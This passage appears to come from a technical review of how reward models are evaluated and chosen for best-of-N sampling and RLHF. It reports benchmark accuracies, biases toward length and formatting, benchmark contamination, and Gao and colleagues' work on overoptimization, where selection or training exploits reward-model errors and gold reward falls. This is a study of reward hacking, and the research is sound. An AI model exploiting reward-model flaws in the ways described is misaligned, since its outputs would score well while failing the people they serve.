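Malik and colleagues reduced label noise in their factuality domain by having GPT-4o label the answers and Claude Sonnet 3.7 check the labels. They discarded the items on which the two models disagreed, about 30% of the total. This should have removed many bad labels, but it probably removed difficult cases too. It also can't catch a false statement that both models label as true.

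### Length, format and familiar style

RM-Bench shows how much a reward model can depend on style. The top model in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, had an average accuracy of 70.1%. It scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones, where the answers match in style, and 46.6% on hard ones, where the wrong answer is longer or better formatted. The hard score is below chance, and on hard mathematics comparisons it was only 28.4%.

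A preference for plain answers can be just as distorting. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 57.5% on easy comparisons and 69.4% on hard ones, and averaged 64.8% across easy, normal and hard. A team that knows how its policy writes can learn more from the three separate accuracies than from the average. If all of the policy's answers have a similar length and format, normal accuracy is the closest match to the comparisons the reward model will make.

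Sometimes the formatting of a benchmark's answers reveals which one is preferred. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) noticed in *reWordBench* that every preferred mathematics answer in RewardBench puts the result in a LaTeX box, while every rejected one puts it under the heading "# Answer". When they swapped the two formats, the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 fell from 95% to 73%, while that of another reward model, InternLM2-20B, stayed at about 94%.

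Reward models also tend to rank text higher when it comes from the language model they were built from. Malik and colleagues found this by comparing how reward models ranked eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. A benchmark with answers from only one model family could therefore favour reward models from that family, which is one reason RewardBench 2 uses answers from many models. In its instruction-following domain, all four answers to a prompt come from the same model, so that differences in general quality don't obscure whether an answer obeys the prompt's constraint.

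### Contamination and tuning

A reward model's training data may include the benchmark's prompts. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that Skywork's developers removed 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts when they released version 0.2 of their data, which has about 80,000 pairs. New prompts prevent this overlap only until someone publishes them, and those in RewardBench 2 have been public since 2025. Later training sets are also much larger. *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, the paper on the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, describes training on 26 million preference pairs. In a set that large, a search for identical prompts could miss many paraphrased ones.

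Developers can also overfit a benchmark without training on it, by trying many versions of a reward model and keeping the one with the highest score. If ten versions were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of one point, the highest score would be about 1.5 points too high on average. The inflation is smaller in practice because all the versions are tested on the same prompts, so their errors tend to go in the same direction.

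Malik and colleagues suggest that outside developers may have tuned their models to the original RewardBench. Scores on the old and new versions correlated less closely for outside models than for the team's own, which had not been tuned to the new version. But a wider range of quality also raises a correlation, and the team had deliberately trained some poor models. Across 17 of the team's models, the correlation is 0.97. Recalculating it from the published scores without the three weakest models gives about 0.90. The choice of models could therefore explain some of the difference.

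Holding back part of a benchmark for the final test guards against tuning, but the smaller test set makes the score less precise. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties domain, uses 100 items from each of the other five to develop its method, and tests on the rest. Only 60 instruction-following items remain, so an accuracy of 50% there would have a 95% interval of nearly 13 points either way. Its average also isn't comparable with the official ranking, since it covers different items and domains.

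Even two scores reported for the same benchmark may not be comparable. In 2024, Liu and colleagues reported that InternLM2-20B averaged 68.3 on RM-Bench and scored 50.7 on its hard comparisons. A later table, reproduced in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), lists an average of 72.1 and a hard score of 62.8 for the same model. A team should run all its candidates through the same code instead of collecting scores from different papers.

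### What happens when the wording changes

If a reward model judges content, its choices should survive changes that leave the content alone. Wu and colleagues altered RewardBench items in 28 ways and tested ten of its top reward models. Not every change applied to every item. The effects varied widely:

| Change to the items | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | −2 to −1 |
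| Typos using neighbouring keys | −17 to +6 |
| Translation into Spanish and back, five times | −15 to −5 |
| Lookalike characters from other alphabets | −39 to −20 |
| Comments calling correct code "bad" and faulty code "good" | −86 to −35 |

Paraphrasing by a language model typically lowered benchmark scores by 8 to 16 points. The misleading code comments are a deliberate attack, so a team whose policy never produces such comments might ignore that result. Paraphrases are closer to normal use, because a policy can express the same answer in many ways.

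Some of the loss may come from the paraphrases. Wu and colleagues used Llama-3-70B to write them and checked only a small number by hand, so the rewriting may have obscured the flaw that made one answer worse. But that can't explain the loss from swapping answer formats in mathematics, because the swap left the solutions unchanged.

The classifier that was originally most accurate lost its lead after 18 of the 28 changes. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) later used the same tests to compare training methods for reward models built on Gemma and Qwen.

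Training a reward model to be robust can improve its choices even if it lowers its benchmark accuracy. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. On the original RewardBench chat items, it scored 90.5%, compared with 93.6% for a conventionally trained version. On altered versions of those items, the robust model scored 82.6% and the conventional one 78.3%. When each model picked the best of 64 responses, a language-model judge preferred the robust model's choices more often, in up to 59% of comparisons. The judge, Llama-3-70B, had also written the training paraphrases, so it might have favoured the model trained on them. The robust model kept its advantage when the responses were of nearly equal length.

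### Whether the leaders are still separable

The top scores on RM-Bench are now close to the maximum. *Patterning in Practice* lists two versions of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B at 96.0 and 92.8, with hard accuracies of 93.5% and 86.5%. The 2024 leader's hard accuracy was 46.6%. The 3.2-point gap between the two versions' scores exceeds the 95% margin of about 2 points, even if each prompt counts as a single observation, so the two can be told apart. But scores this high leave little room to distinguish better models. Newer benchmarks cover more specialized uses, such as *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) for research reports.

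RewardBench 2 has more room at the top. In the ranking by Malik and colleagues, the five leaders score 84.1, 82.1, 80.5, 80.0 and 79.5. All of them date from 2025, so the ranking says nothing about the language models of 2026 as judges. The top two compare as follows:

| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 87.2 | −2.6 |
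| Precise instruction following | 66.3 | 54.4 | +11.9 |
| Math | 77.6 | 72.7 | +4.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | +5.4 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 96.8 | +1.6 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | −8.9 |
| Average | 84.1 | 82.1 | +2.0 |

If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the 95% interval for the difference in their averages would extend about 3 points either way, so these scores alone don't show that Skywork is better overall. Strong models often fail on the same prompts, so an item-by-item comparison might show a clear lead. It would do so if the models' results on individual items correlated at roughly 0.5 or more. With the same margin of about 3 points, the models in second to fifth place can't be separated by their averages either.

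Skywork's overall lead depends on instruction following, where it got 19 more of the 160 prompts right. Without that domain, the averages would be 87.7 and 87.6. The scoring may also have slightly favored LMUnit, a language-model judge, because Malik and colleagues tried two prompting methods for each such judge and reported the better result.

The evidence is clearer within some domains. Sampling error would not easily explain Skywork's leads in safety and instruction following, although the instruction-following lead is only barely large enough to say so. LMUnit's lead in Ties could be sampling error, because that domain has only 102 prompts. For a team whose users often set exact constraints on format or wording, the instruction-following lead is a better reason to choose Skywork than its two-point overall lead.

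## Choosing a reward model for best-of-N: where accuracy predicts well, and where it stops

Best-of-N sampling resembles a benchmark more than any other use of a reward model does, so if benchmark accuracy can predict the results of any search, it should predict these. Under idealized conditions, accuracy determines the result exactly. This section starts with that case and then examines which of the conditions fail in practice.

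### When the errors are random noise

Suppose the gold rewards of a policy's answers to a prompt follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and each score is the answer's gold reward plus independent normal noise. Let ρ be the correlation between scores and gold rewards. For two answers drawn at random, the difference in score and the difference in gold reward are also normal with correlation ρ. The reward model orders the pair correctly when both differences have the same sign, which happens with this probability:

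accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

The result of best-of-N depends on ρ too. Let m(N) be the average of the highest of N draws from a standard normal curve, which is 1.77 for N = 16. The winning score is on average m(N) standard deviations above the mean score. The winner's gold reward is less exceptional, because some of its high score is luck:

expected gold gain = ρ · m(N), in standard deviations of gold reward

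An accuracy of 75% means that arcsin(ρ) = π/4, so ρ is 0.71. At N = 16 the gain is then 0.71 × 1.77, or about 1.25 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 for perfect selection. Other accuracies give these gains:

| Accuracy | ρ | Gain at N = 16 | Gain at N = 64 | Gain at N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 1.04 | 1.38 | 1.66 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 1.25 | 1.66 | 2.00 |
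| 80% | 0.81 | 1.43 | 1.90 | 2.29 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.68 | 2.23 | 2.69 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 2.83 |

Here the more accurate reward model performs better at every N, and drawing more samples always helps. A reward model with 80% accuracy does as well with 16 samples as one with 75% accuracy does with about 28.

The selected answers will still be worse on average than their scores suggest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analysed the same case and showed that expected gold reward rises linearly with the score, with a slope equal to the gold reward's share of the total variance. At 75% accuracy that share is one half, so an answer that scores 2 points above average has a gold reward only 1 point above average, on average. They call this effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once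 it becomes a target. It reduces the gain from selection but never turns it into a loss.

The formula uses accuracy on pairs of answers from the policy itself, which public benchmarks don't measure. Suppose the gold rewards and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1, which gives 75% accuracy. If the team switches to a more consistent policy whose answers vary half as much in quality, the reward model's benchmark score stays the same, but with the same noise its accuracy on the policy's answers falls to 65%. The gain at N = 16 falls from 1.25 to 0.39 on the original scale, because the reward model ranks the answers less accurately and the answers differ less in quality.

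### How a reward model with 98% accuracy can fail

Now suppose the errors are systematic. A reward model ranks answers correctly, except that it gives its highest scores to one rare kind of bad answer, which makes up 1% of the policy's samples. It gets a pair wrong only when exactly one of the two answers is of this kind, which happens in 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2%, of pairs. Its accuracy is therefore about 98%.

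Best-of-N returns a bad answer whenever the sample contains at least one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99^N. To compare this reward model with the noisy one at 75% accuracy, suppose ordinary answers follow a standard normal curve and each bad answer is three standard deviations below their average:

| N | Chance that the 98% model returns a bad answer | Average gain, 98% model | Average gain, 75% model |
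|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.06 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 47% | −0.19 | 1.66 |
| 256 | 92% | −2.56 | 2.00 |

The 98% model is the better choice at N = 4, slightly worse at N = 16, and worse than picking an answer at random at N = 64. Its accuracy is the same in every row because accuracy measures how often the model misranks a pair, whereas best-of-N performance depends on which of the N answers it scores highest. A claim that a reward model works for best-of-N is therefore incomplete without a value for N.

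A benchmark in which the reward model picks the best of four answers wouldn't expose this flaw. If the reward model overrated 1% of the benchmark's wrong answers, it would fail on about 3% of the items and score about 97%. If the benchmark's builders took their wrong answers from models that never make this mistake, the reward model would score 100%.

Real judges can also differ much more in picking winners than in ordering pairs. Zhou and colleagues tested language models as judges on both tasks in RMB. On harmlessness, Mixtral-8x7B ordered 67.1% of pairs correctly and Llama-3.1-8B 65.3%. But Mixtral ranked the winner above every loser in 49.1% of the lists, while Llama did so in only 26.7%. A judge fails a list if it ranks even one loser above the winner, so it fails more lists when the same number of errors is spread across more of them.

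### What the best-of-N studies found

The largest study comes from Malik and colleagues, who compared RewardBench 2 scores with best-of-16 results for 113 reward models. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open model, on seven sets of tasks covering mathematics, programming, general reasoning, factual questions, exact instructions and open-ended chat. Each reward model chose one answer per prompt, and the team graded the chosen answers as if they were the policy's only ones. The reward models' average results had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with their benchmark scores. (A Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and 1 is a perfect fit.)

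Among the benchmark's six domains, factuality correlated most strongly with the average result. The mathematics domain was especially predictive of results on mathematics and programming tasks. The correlations were weaker for IFEval, which checks whether answers obey exact instructions, and for PopQA, a set of factual questions. Results on those two tasks also correlated less with results on the other five, so the weaker correlations may not reflect a flaw in the benchmark. Even so, a team whose users mostly set exact constraints has less reason to rely on the 0.87 correlation.

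It is unclear how much of this correlation is prediction, because the benchmark and the best-of-16 test are nearly the same task. A reward model picks a correct answer from four finished ones on the benchmark and from 16 in the test. The prompts do differ, since Malik and colleagues checked theirs for overlap with twenty common evaluations, so the correlation shows that the ability carries over to new questions. In the terms of a validity argument, that mostly supports generalization and gives little support for extrapolation to a much larger N or a very different policy.

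The 113 reward models are also not independent tests of the benchmark, because many of them are probably closely related. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models for the project from a handful of base models and two main collections of preference data, varying the learning rate and the number of training passes. A base model that happens to do well on both the benchmark and the tasks would contribute many points to the correlation.

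The range of quality matters even more, as it did for the correlation between the two versions of RewardBench. Malik and colleagues published best-of-16 results for the same 17 reward models. The three weak ones come from a group that the team trained on reversed preferences, and the worst scores 6.1 on RewardBench 2, well below random guessing. The published figures give these correlations with best-of-16 results:

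| Benchmark | All 17 models | Without the three weak models |
|---|---|---|
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, human preference | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, correctness | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| RewardBench | 0.95 | 0.43 |

A team choosing a reward model would not consider the three weak ones, so the right-hand column is closer to the decision it faces. All five benchmarks separate broken reward models from working ones, but they differ in how well they separate the working ones from each other, and RewardBench 2 ranks fourth at this. With only 14 models, chance could account for much of the difference between benchmarks. Leaving out the next weakest model as well would lower the figure for RewardBench 2 from 0.65 to 0.49.

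Even with a correlation of 0.65, one reward model can beat another on the benchmark and do worse in best-of-N. Two of the models started from the same Tulu model. The one trained on the Skywork preference data scored 66.7 on RewardBench 2 and 50.0 in the best-of-16 test, while the one trained on the Tulu preference data scored 60.0 and 53.6. Malik and colleagues found that Skywork data mainly helps with safety and staying on topic, while Tulu data helps with factuality. None of the seven tasks in the best-of-16 test covers safety, so the safety gains that raised the Skywork model's benchmark score could not help it there. A team can avoid this problem by weighting the benchmark's domains to match its own prompts. Choosing the model with the highest RewardBench 2 score would also have worked, since it had the best best-of-16 result of the 17 models.

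The choice of policy probably also raised the correlation. Malik and colleagues first tried three stronger policies, including Llama-3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5-7B Instruct. These policies got so many of their 16 answers right that choosing among the answers barely tested the reward model, and results on different tasks stopped correlating with each other. Using a weaker policy was reasonable for testing a benchmark, but it means the 0.87 comes from a setting where answers vary a lot in quality. A reward model helps less when the answers are nearly equal, as in the calculation with the more consistent policy. A team with a strong policy can expect to learn about a reward model only from prompts that the policy often gets wrong.

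Two smaller studies found a relationship in the same direction. Liu and colleagues used reward models to select answers from Tulu-2-13B on a programming benchmark and a mathematics benchmark. Selecting with reward models that had higher RM-Bench scores led to larger gains over the policy's ordinary output, but the study reports no correlation coefficient for best-of-N.

Zhou and colleagues ranked reward models by their best-of-5 results and compared this ranking with the models' benchmark rankings. They tested general ability, hard chat prompts and resistance to harmful requests separately. RMB's rankings correlated positively with the best-of-5 rankings, and its best-of-N lists generally correlated better than its pairs. RewardBench's rankings correlated poorly. The study covered only reward models that output a score directly, and RMB's leaderboard has eight of those, so a few swapped places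 could change the correlation a lot. Zhou and colleagues also had to match each policy to the difficulty of the test, because otherwise the policy's answers were too similar to tell apart.

None of these three correlation studies went beyond 16 samples. They support using a benchmark to choose a reward model for small N. They can't rule out the kind of error that ruins best-of-256, because a reward model with that error could still do reasonably well at N = 16.

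### Overoptimization

Gao and colleagues tested best-of-N at much larger N. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers with a small reward model and measured their quality with the large one.

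A single pool of scored answers is enough to estimate best-of-N results for every N up to the size of the pool. With four answers in the pool and N = 2, there are six possible pairs. The answer with the highest score is selected from three of them, the second-highest from two and the third-highest from one. Averaging their gold rewards with weights of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 gives the expected gold reward for best-of-2. Gao and colleagues used this method to trace how the gold reward changes as N grows.

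They plotted the results against the KL divergence between the best-of-N answers and the policy's ordinary answers. To calculate it, rank all possible answers by score from u = 0 (lowest) to u = 1 (highest). Best-of-N multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by N · u^(N−1), since the other N − 1 samples must all rank below it. The average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers is:

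KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The divergence is 1.8 at N = 16, 5.9 at N = 1,000 and 10.0 at N = 60,000. It doesn't depend on the reward model, so it measures how strongly best-of-N selects, regardless of which responses score highest.

The gold reward first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the divergence, and gold reward measured from the policy's starting level, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit well:

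best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. For best-of-N, α sets how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain would be 0.90 at N = 16, peak at 1.00 near N = 150, and fall to 0.66 by N = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results at N = 60,000.

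The α term matches the favourable case with normal noise. For large N, the average highest draw m(N) grows roughly as the square root of 2 log N, and the divergence is about log N − 1, so the gain is nearly proportional to d. Random noise lowers α but can't make the curve turn down. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra words stop helping. Raising N produces more of these extreme answers. Gao and colleagues call this extremal Goodhart and link it to β.

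A leaderboard gives neither coefficient, but a static test might still give some information about them. Gao and colleagues compared reward models that had reached similar losses on held-out pairs through different combinations of size and training data, and found that their gold rewards at N = 1,000 were also similar. They call this weak evidence that the loss predicts how well a reward model withstands optimization. The conditions were unusually good for a static test, because the held-out pairs came from the policy itself and the gold reward model that labelled them also judged the final answers. Public benchmarks usually meet neither condition.

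Larger reward models had a smaller β. More training data generally helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from selection, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller one's.

A team can't use the divergence at which best-of-N peaks as a limit for PPO. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-N did for the same improvement, and it peaked at a higher divergence. When they plotted gold reward against the reward model's own score instead of divergence, the two methods looked more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

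### How large N can safely be

More recently, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, relate how much selection a reward model can support to its mean squared error ε² on the policy's answers and to coverage, which describes how readily the policy produces good answers. If one answer in 100 is excellent, a policy that gave only those answers would make each 100 times as likely, so the coverage coefficient C would be 100. A higher coefficient means that good answers are harder to find.

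They prove that, for any selection method, there are cases in which it loses at least this much compared with the better policy:

loss ≥ ¼ · √(C · ε²)

In the example with 98% accuracy, suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the reward model gives a 1 instead of a 0 to bad answers that make up 1% of the total. The mean squared error is only 0.01, but with C = 100, the bound is a quarter of the reward scale. An error that looks negligible on average can seriously mislead a search for equally rare answers, because the scores alone may not show which of those answers are excellent and which are overrated.

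N therefore has to be large enough that the samples include a good answer, but not so large that answers the reward model overrates usually win. Huang and colleagues show that best-of-N can do as well as any method if N is well chosen and the policy meets a strict coverage condition. Under weaker conditions best-of-N falls short, and it can get worse if N is too large.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect the limit to the amount of preference data. In their model, gold rewards are independent normal draws, M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, K is the divergence allowed, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With σ for the standard deviation of gold reward, the gain can't exceed:

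σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Once K passes the logarithm, more selection can't raise this limit, and the team needs more data. For best-of-N, K is about log N − 1, so the number of samples N that the data can support grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons M. Nobody knows p for a real policy, so the team can use the formula to decide how to scale N as M grows, but not to choose a starting value.

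Aouad and colleagues tested how the formula depends on M, the number of training comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and much smaller reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each smaller model, they found the best result at any N up to 8,192. For the smallest, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these best results and log M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is uncertain. A straight line in M explained only 57.1%. For the two larger reward models, the square-root form fitted detectably better than log M when the labels had no noise. Under either form, the returns from adding comparisons diminish quickly. They did not test human preferences or train a policy.

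### Making best-of-N more cautious

Soft best-of-N relies less on the highest score, which can be wrong, by drawing one of the N answers at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives limits on the loss from both soft and ordinary best-of-N. The limit for ordinary best-of-N grows with the reward model's largest error. When the reward model is prone to overoptimization, the soft version has the tighter limit under some conditions. In an experiment with a weak reward model, soft best-of-N reduced the damage from a large N.

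Huang and colleagues propose a more elaborate method, which accepts or rejects samples so that no answer becomes too much more likely than it was under the policy. They prove that its results don't get worse as N grows. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, while the accuracy of their method levelled off.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that this treats all unusual answers alike and so rejects some good ones. They lower the scores of individual answers instead. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal state on typical answers from the policy. When the network predicts badly, the answer is probably unlike the typical ones, so the system subtracts a penalty in proportion to the error:

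cautious score = reward model's score − λ · prediction error

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The team sampled up to 512 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, scored them mainly with an older open reward model called OASST, and trained the penalty only on GSM8K problems. They also tried selecting by the penalty alone, which means returning the most typical answer. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and then at N = 512:

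| Selection method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak. It took about as much computation as the reward model's own score. Yu and colleagues also tried two newer small reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series on GSM8K. Both did worse than OASST, and their results rose and fell in the same way.

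The penalty can't make up for a reward model that is poor at judging the task. On BigBench-Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning problems, ordinary best-of-512 was right 1.7% of the time. Adding the penalty raised this to 11.0%, but returning the most typical answer, without using the reward model, did twice as well.

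## Choosing a reward model for RLHF: what the correlation studies found

To test whether a benchmark predicts RLHF results, researchers have to train a separate policy with each reward model. Malik and colleagues needed two days on 16 GPUs for each PPO run, while scoring an 8-billion-parameter reward model on their benchmark took about eight minutes. The RLHF studies are therefore small. The largest compares 17 reward models, while the largest best-of-N study compares 113. With so few models, a single one can change an RLHF study's result completely.

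Several of the studies report a Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and ignores the gaps between scores. It is 1 if the more accurate of two reward models always trained the better policy, and −1 if it always trained the worse one.

### Ten reward models that differ only in label noise

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same preference data, reversing a different share of the labels for each. They then used each model to train a policy with PPO. The policies and the reward models all started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

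Each reward model took a turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as candidates, which gave 90 combinations from only ten PPO runs. A candidate's accuracy was how often it ordered RewardBench's response pairs in the same way as the gold model. To measure how well a candidate had guided training, the team used what they call the normalised drop ratio. If G is a policy's average gold reward, the ratio is:

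(G(policy trained with the candidate) − G(starting policy)) / (G(policy trained with the gold model) − G(starting policy))

Suppose the starting policy has a gold reward of 1.0. Training with the gold model raises it to 3.0, and training with the candidate raises it to 2.2. The ratio is 1.2 / 2.0, or 0.6, so the candidate produced 60% of the gain that the gold model did. Despite the name, a higher ratio is better. A negative ratio means that training with the candidate made the policy worse.

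| Relation between accuracy and the ratio | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate candidate | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The last row is the most relevant to a team that will use only one reward model. The most accurate candidate scores 1 if its policy turns out best of the nine, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Picking a candidate at random would score 0.31 on average. Choosing by accuracy did clearly better, but it often missed the best candidate, especially with PPO.

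Several of these conditions made it easier for accuracy to predict the quality of the final policies. The gold model that labelled the test pairs also judged those policies, and the test and the training used the same prompts. The candidates differed only in how many wrong labels they were trained on, whereas reward models on a leaderboard also differ in size, data and starting model. But the team ran PPO without a KL penalty, which left more room for overoptimization than most developers would allow.

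The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and PPO results weakened when the test prompts no longer matched the training prompts. Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite a growing share of the test prompts, and the Spearman correlation fell steadily even when the rewriting kept the meaning. The correlation with best-of-N results was less sensitive to paraphrasing.

Wen and colleagues also split RewardBench into categories. For best-of-N, results on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics pairs, but only 0.24 with accuracy on code pairs. For PPO, mathematics results had a correlation of 0.15 with mathematics accuracy and 0.31 with safety accuracy. The researchers suggest that different kinds of prompts affect each other during PPO because every update changes the same policy. Weighting a benchmark's domains to match the product's prompts is therefore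 sensible for best-of-N but has much less support for PPO.

The most predictive test pairs also differed between best-of-N and PPO. The team sorted several responses to each prompt by gold reward and built pairs from different parts of the ranking. The best predictor of best-of-N results was accuracy on pairs of a middling response and a poor one. For PPO, it was accuracy on pairs of a top response and a middling one. PPO pushes the policy further towards high rewards, so it depends more on whether the reward model can tell good responses from very good ones. RewardBench tests an easier distinction, between a strong model's answer and a weak model's.

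Testing five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from about 0.64 for both methods to at most 0.68 for best-of-N and 0.69 for PPO. With the total number of responses held constant, adding responses to each prompt was generally better than adding prompts. But ranking five responses takes more human comparisons than ranking two. When Wen and colleagues held the number of comparisons constant, extra responses still helped for best-of-N but made no significant difference for PPO.

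### Nine reward models judged by human votes

A simulated gold reward may not behave like people's preferences. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) collected human votes on policies trained with different reward models and used the results to check their own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations.

The benchmark has two parts. The human preference part uses 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. The votes came from 6,120 people and covered 20 models. The correctness part uses 2,555 prompts from five existing tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and instruction following, with 32 answers to each prompt sampled from a single model. It excludes most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct, because those are of little use for testing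 a reward model.

They then chose nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model built its own preference data from them. Its top-scoring response became the preferred one, and the rejected response came from a random position in its ranking. Frick and colleagues trained a copy of the policy on each dataset with DPO and put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024. Visitors cast 12,190 votes in comparisons among these policies and three unmodified Llama models:

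| Reward model used in training | Arena score |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 |
| *None (the starting policy)* | *1178* |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 |

Accuracy on the human preference part predicted these scores better than any other measure tested, with a Pearson correlation of about 0.77. Measures that pooled many votes did worse. A reward model's ability to rank the 20 language models in the right order had almost no relation to how well the policy it trained performed. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the policy's performance.

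The nine trained policies span only 44 points, and each score has a 95% interval of about 10 points either way. A 44-point lead on this scale means winning about 56% of comparisons, so even the best and worst policies were fairly close. The votes separate the top four policies from the bottom four but can't establish the order within either group. The policies trained with the bottom four reward models scored about the same as the starting policy.

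A correlation of 0.77 from nine reward models has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Even this interval is probably optimistic, because Frick and colleagues compared more than 70 combinations of measure and category against the same nine results, and the highest of so many correlations will be partly due to chance. They also tried judging each reward model by its weakest categories, which raised the correlation to 0.80. They argue that a policy can exploit any weakness during training, which may be true, but an increase of 0.03 is too small to support it.

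The result for correctness depends heavily on one reward model, Athene-RM-70B. Calculated from the published accuracies, the correlation between average correctness accuracy and Arena score is about 0.6 with that model and about 0.3 without it. Four members of the team had also worked on Athene, although voters didn't know which reward model had trained the policy they were judging.

The benchmark, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena, so this is strong evidence only for teams whose users resemble Arena visitors. Part of the correlation may reflect a preference for the same style in both the benchmark and the final votes. When the researchers adjusted the Arena scores for style, the correlations with human preference accuracy fell slightly, but those with correctness did not change.

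RewardBench's negative correlation is not a reason to prefer low scorers. All nine reward models scored well on it, so small differences decided their order, and some of those differences may have come from training on material similar to the benchmark's. The two Skywork models date from before Skywork removed the training pairs that overlapped with RewardBench's prompts, and neither improved the policy. A later paper, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), describes training one policy with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters and offers a similar explanation. Overall, RewardBench scores tracked the reward models' quality, but gains above about 90 did not reliably produce a more helpful policy. Training with the smallest reward model mostly made the policy's answers longer, a flaw that mattered more than a point or two on the benchmark.

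### Seventeen reward models and a plateau

Malik and colleagues ran the largest of these studies. They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO using 17 of their own reward models and measured each policy's average score on nine tasks. The starting policy scored 54.1, and a version that Tulu 3's developers had trained with DPO scored 60.3. Most of the reward models were trained on preference data that was also used for the DPO version.

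Nine of the reward models scored between 50 and 69 on RewardBench 2 and had the same origins as the policy, as defined in the next table. The policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best came from a reward model with a benchmark score of only 56. Two reward models with the same listed settings produced policies 0.8 points apart, so retraining alone could account for most of the differences. Above a benchmark score of about 50, a better score did not lead to a better policy.

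The reward models with the highest benchmark scores did worse than these nine. Each row below gives results for reward models trained with the same learning rate and one pass through the data. If a cell has two numbers, they come from separate reward models with the same settings.

| Starting model of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
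| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.6, 72.1 | 56.4, 55.7 | 54.5, 55.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0, 58.9 | 53.6, 53.0 | 59.5, 60.3 |
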